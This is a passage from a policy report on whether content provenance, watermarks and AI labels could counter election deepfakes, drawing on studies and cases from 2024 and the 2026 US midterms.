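Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for had survived, including Google's SynthID watermark. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files, which other platforms could later read. The results support using what the NSA and its partners call Durable Content Credentials, which are backed up by a watermark and a fingerprint (a compact description of the image itself), though platforms still have to look for these signals.

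All these tests start with a newly generated file, usually with its marks intact. Voters may see a picture after several people have copied it, or one from a tool that never signs its output. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied posts already in circulation, collecting 10,722 from the same four platforms and examining 500 by hand. They had found 400 of the 500 with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, using a broad legal definition that covers realistic scenes as well as real people. Only 14 of the 43 (33 per cent) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

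The 33 per cent figure is closer to a voter's experience than the 61 per cent from the uploads, though 43 posts is a small sample and the search terms covered much more than elections. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. A label also does not always show that a platform read a mark. In the full collection, creators had added roughly 40 per cent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the only two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added them.

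The platforms have changed their rules again since September. In November, X was testing an automatic way to tag AI posts (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). In December, Instagram put more of the responsibility for labelling on creators (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), and Facebook moved to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). Facebook's penalty gives honest creators a reason to disclose, but for everyone else it depends on Facebook recognising the content without their help.

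### How people judge media with provenance

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to credentials that do appear on screen. They showed 595 adults in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos, most of them from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with an added icon that opened a C2PA-style history of each item, and rated everything again.

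The history helped people recognise doctored pictures. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.92 points for lifestyle content and 0.82 for national content, which included politics. Agreement with true claims did not change significantly in feeds where every credential was intact. It rose by only 0.20 points for honest items with intact credentials in feeds that also contained faulty ones.

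But when an honest item's credential appeared as invalid, agreement with the true claim fell by 1.24 points, more than the drop for the doctored pictures. When the history was incomplete, it fell by 0.45 points. Participants treated a fault in the record as a sign that the picture was false. This makes the technical failures in the pilots more serious, because a newsroom whose old certificate no longer validates, or an observer whose app is missing from a checker's list, could be believed less than if they had never signed.

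The size of these effects is uncertain. Participants rated the same posts twice, and no comparison group saw the plain feed both times, so some of the change may come from seeing the posts again. The researchers also introduced the icons beforehand and directed participants to each post, whereas someone scrolling through a real feed might never open an icon. The false pictures combined existing images, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI deepfakes in particular. Two authors worked for Adobe and one for the BBC, both founders of C2PA. If anything, this makes the finding of damage to honest media more credible, because it runs against their employers' interests.

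Research on simpler AI labels has found a similar mix of benefit and harm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels generally reduced belief in AI images. All of the images were misleading, so the experiment could not show whether labels also reduce belief in honest ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2026, report that labels can help people recognise AI content but can also lower belief in true claims illustrated with it. Labels can even raise belief in misleading AI content that is left unlabelled. With a third of deepfakes labelled, this effect could matter a great deal. Young and colleagues still list people's reactions to a mix of marked and unmarked media among the questions that need research.

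A better experiment would show credentials to a random half of a platform's users during a real campaign and compare what the two halves believed. Only the platforms could run it, and none appears to have published one.

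## The deepfakes recorded in 2024 and what provenance could have done

The lists of fakes that journalists, fact-checkers and researchers kept during 2024 are the best evidence of how many deceptions in a real campaign start with a signed file. Platform tests cannot measure this. The lists were shorter than many people had expected.

### What the lists contain

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted the cases by intent. A fake of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive, while parody, a chatbot's mistake or a candidate's open use of AI did not. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. In one, a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages that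 a clone of his own voice read to voters.

For each of the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost with a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The estimates cover one item at a time and leave out the cost of making a hundred versions and the risk that a hired impersonator talks to a reporter. Still, most of these deceptions did not need AI, and one video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor instead.

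The News Literacy Project, a US education non-profit, catalogued false claims whether or not they involved AI. Its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* gives a final count of 941 false items about the US presidential race, of which only 6 per cent involved AI. Shortly before the vote, the group's *Experts* had classed about 44 per cent of its examples as tricks of context, which it also called cheap fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan quote a figure, probably derived from those two percentages, that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content. In Bangladesh, they found a ratio of over 20 to one.

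So even if every generator, platform and label had worked perfectly, marking AI output could have affected fewer than 60 of the 941 items. Signed originals might have helped with some of the cheap fakes, because a credential can record when and where someone took a picture. But 147 of the items were assertions with no picture or recording to sign.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral. It confirmed 16 cases in the UK general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* adds 11 for the French and European Parliament elections combined, for a total of 27. The institute later found "far higher", though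 still moderate, volumes in the US race, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). The institute's researchers write in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that most of the misleading AI content that went viral in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom claimed to be joking.

All of these numbers are probably too low. Compilers work mostly from news reports, fact-checks and public posts, so they can easily miss a fake circulating in a private messaging group or in a language few fact-checkers read. They also can't list a fake so convincing that nobody catches it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED's database may have many gaps, although a similar German Marshall Fund list, which started in September 2023, had only 133 entries.

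Counts also don't measure effect, since a robocall to thousands of voters and an obscure meme each count as one entry. Sam Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told the UK Parliament that his centre had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result, which is weaker than evidence of no effect. None of the published counts includes how many items carried a Content Credential, so the only way to judge what provenance could have done is to look at individual cases.

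### Following individual cases

In January 2024, a month before the accord, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt. Even if the voice tool had signed its output, the manifest would not have reached voters, because a phone line transmits only sound. A watermark in the sound might have survived the call, but voters had no way to read it.

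Provenance data could have helped investigators trace the New Hampshire robocall that imitated the president's voice, though they identified its source without it. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) credits the state's attorney general with methodical work to identify the source. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning them to ask them not to vote.

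In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video on X that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The video's maker had presented it as a parody, but Musk's post left that out. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the tool that produced the voice. If the tool did sign the file, X would probably have removed the signature, as it was doing with uploads that September. X could still have added an AI label, which might have helped anyone who thought the voice was hers. But Musk owned X, and the accord let each company decide what response was appropriate.

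Donald Trump's "Swifties for Trump" post on Truth Social, his own network, implied that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were flocking to his rallies. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it mixed AI images of women in campaign T-shirts with two real photographs of a supporter who is also a Swift fan. They couldn't tell whether the picture of Swift was made with AI or ordinary editing software, though Calvet-Bademunt describes it as AI-generated. The tools used to make the AI images of women are also unknown.

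Part of Trump's post was a screenshot of someone else's post on X, and screenshots do not keep the original file's credentials. Truth Social had not signed the accord. One group of AI images had the word "satire" on it, and Trump shared it anyway. Credentials on the two real photographs would have been accurate, but they might have made a misleading post look more trustworthy. Swift corrected the record herself on social media.

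Cheap fakes raise a related difficulty. Somebody edited a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. If his party had signed the original, a fact-checker could have proved it was the real version. But the edited copy would most likely have reached voters with no credential, like nearly every other video they saw.

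According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Trump also falsely claimed that a crowd of Harris supporters and the anti-Trump Lincoln Project's montage of his gaffes were AI-generated. Such claims also benefited Democrats. The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* describes attempts to dismiss a genuine photograph of Trump-supporting relatives of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate.

These are examples of the liar's dividend, and in such cases a credential would have to authenticate real footage. If the Harris campaign had signed its crowd photograph, doubters would still have had to trust the campaign they were accusing. A news agency's signature would have been more persuasive, but most large platforms would have removed the signature. Thousands of witnesses and journalists' own pictures refuted the claim that the photograph was fake, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explained. A signature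 would matter far more for a recording with only one witness. The accord did not directly address the liar's dividend, because its definition of deceptive content covers fakes but not false claims that something is fake.

Stockwell describes a British case in which an accurate credential could have backfired. People claimed that a parliamentary candidate did not exist because the candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited. The rumour was false, but it led to online abuse. A Content Credential could have confirmed an AI edit without showing that the candidate was real.

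### How image generators treated requests for candidates

The recorded cases are a poor guide to how easily people could have made more. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They took 200 headlines about eight politicians, including Trump, Harris and Biden, from both high- and low-quality news sites. An OpenAI model turned each headline into a prompt for a photograph, then reworded it to make a second. The researchers sent the 400 prompts to three image generators every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per generator.

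| Generator | Requests blocked | Pattern over time | If it blocked one wording, how often it blocked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 1,227 (17.04%) | Generally 15–20% each week | 25% |
| Stability AI (Stable Image Core) | 1,063 (14.76%) | Almost none until late October, then about 64% until two weeks after the vote | 96% |
| StarryAI (RealVisXL) | 0 | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI was much stricter than its percentage suggests, because it also rewrote the prompts it accepted. After rewriting, only 1 per cent contained a politician's name, and most of those used a phrase like "a man named Vance". A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for an unnamed white male politician.

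Stability AI allowed almost everything until two weeks before polling day. It then blocked 96 per cent of requests for people on the presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent of those for other politicians, with no clear change in its published policy. When one of the two companies blocked a prompt, the other blocked it only about 10 per cent of the time.

This weakens the first step in the chain, signing by the tool. OpenAI signed its images but kept real candidates out of nearly all of them, so somebody who wanted a fake photograph of Harris had good reason to use another tool. If the companies that sign images also refuse to depict real candidates, the most deceptive images will tend to be unsigned.

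Greene and colleagues did not check for provenance marks, so they can't confirm how often this happened. They also did not measure how many such images people posted, but there was certainly demand for pictures of the candidates. OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for them in the month before the election. Microsoft, a signatory, supported the project by Greene and colleagues.

### Why the year was quieter than feared

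Even an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, the accord's host, judged AI disinformation campaigns "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected" (Carr and Köhler, 2024, *AI-pocalypse Now?*). There is less agreement about why, and the reason affects whether provenance is worth pursuing.

Kapoor and Narayanan think people worried too much about the supply of misinformation. AI makes it cheaper to produce, but people seek out claims that fit what they already believe, and there were plenty of those before AI. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) add evidence that voters' minds are hard to change with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also argue that making a fake more realistic adds little, because people who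 like its message will accept a crude one.

The Swift post fits this view well. Its pictures only had to appeal to people who already supported Trump, and the "satire" label didn't prevent that. The robocall fits less well, because the people who answered the phone hadn't sought it out, and a caller can try to discourage people from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate.

If the demand argument is right, AI labels will have little effect on people who enjoy what a fake says. The argument is weaker against using provenance to authenticate real footage. Simon and Altay expect a poor-quality video from the BBC to have much more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to authenticate it. A signature that survived copying would let people confirm that a clip came from the BBC. Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000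 participants, who were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Vouching for real footage therefore seems more useful than labelling fakes.

Frazier gives more credit to the AI companies and to public policy. He describes how Anthropic tightened its rules on election misuse and monitored how people used its chatbot, and how OpenAI looked for and stopped covert operations. He wants governments to require such measures, partly because future executives may drop them. The robocall supports his case for public enforcement. But his evidence on the companies comes mainly from their own reports, and his account leaves out provenance.

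The Princeton results also make it unlikely that safeguards were the main reason 2024 had fewer election deepfakes than feared. For most of the campaign, people could get pictures of candidates from Stability AI and StarryAI almost without restriction. Safeguards may still have stopped particular abuses.

Stockwell accepts that AI did not decide the elections but worries about slower damage. His centre found that some voters were unsure whether the election material they saw was authentic. The false claims about Harris's crowd and the British candidate show that this concern has some basis, but they don't show that trust fell over the year. Showing that would take repeated surveys.

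His remedy is a form of provenance: the UK would amend its Elections Act to require digitally edited campaign adverts to carry a record of how they were edited and by whom. That would put the duty on campaigns, which are easier to identify than anonymous forgers. The remedy would still depend on platforms preserving the record, and faulty credentials could add to the confusion.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

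The 2024 counts are out of date. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) found that disinformation in the 2025 elections was more sophisticated, which made it harder to debunk. In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. By September the number was at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a tally of 220 ads in October.

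*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported after the vote that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large partly because 2024 spending was so low. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (People's Daily Online, 2026) put it at about $50,000. The project considers its totals underestimates because it finds these ads through disclaimers, news reports and its own viewing.

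The project counts any ad made with the help of AI, deceptive or not, so its figures are not comparable with the 39 deceptive cases from 2024. But some of the ads show events that never happened. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six that mocked James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact reported that in one, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus a radical feminist.

The main question with such ads is whether viewers realise that the scene is invented. In the September count, 69 per cent of the ads had no AI disclaimer. No federal rule requires one, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many ads without disclosure. The count includes ads on broadcast television, where viewers have no file to check or icon to open, so a short, readable on-screen disclaimer would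 help them more than a signed manifest.

Voters who asked a chatbot to identify a deepfake often got no help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center ran between February and August and followed up in October. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. This is a missed opportunity to use provenance marks, since a company that marks its images could let its own chatbot check for the mark.

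Many of the rumours around the vote spread without fake media. Open Measures, which monitors harmful content online, reported in *After the Vote* that thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling places and speculated that someone had caused them deliberately. The rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results.
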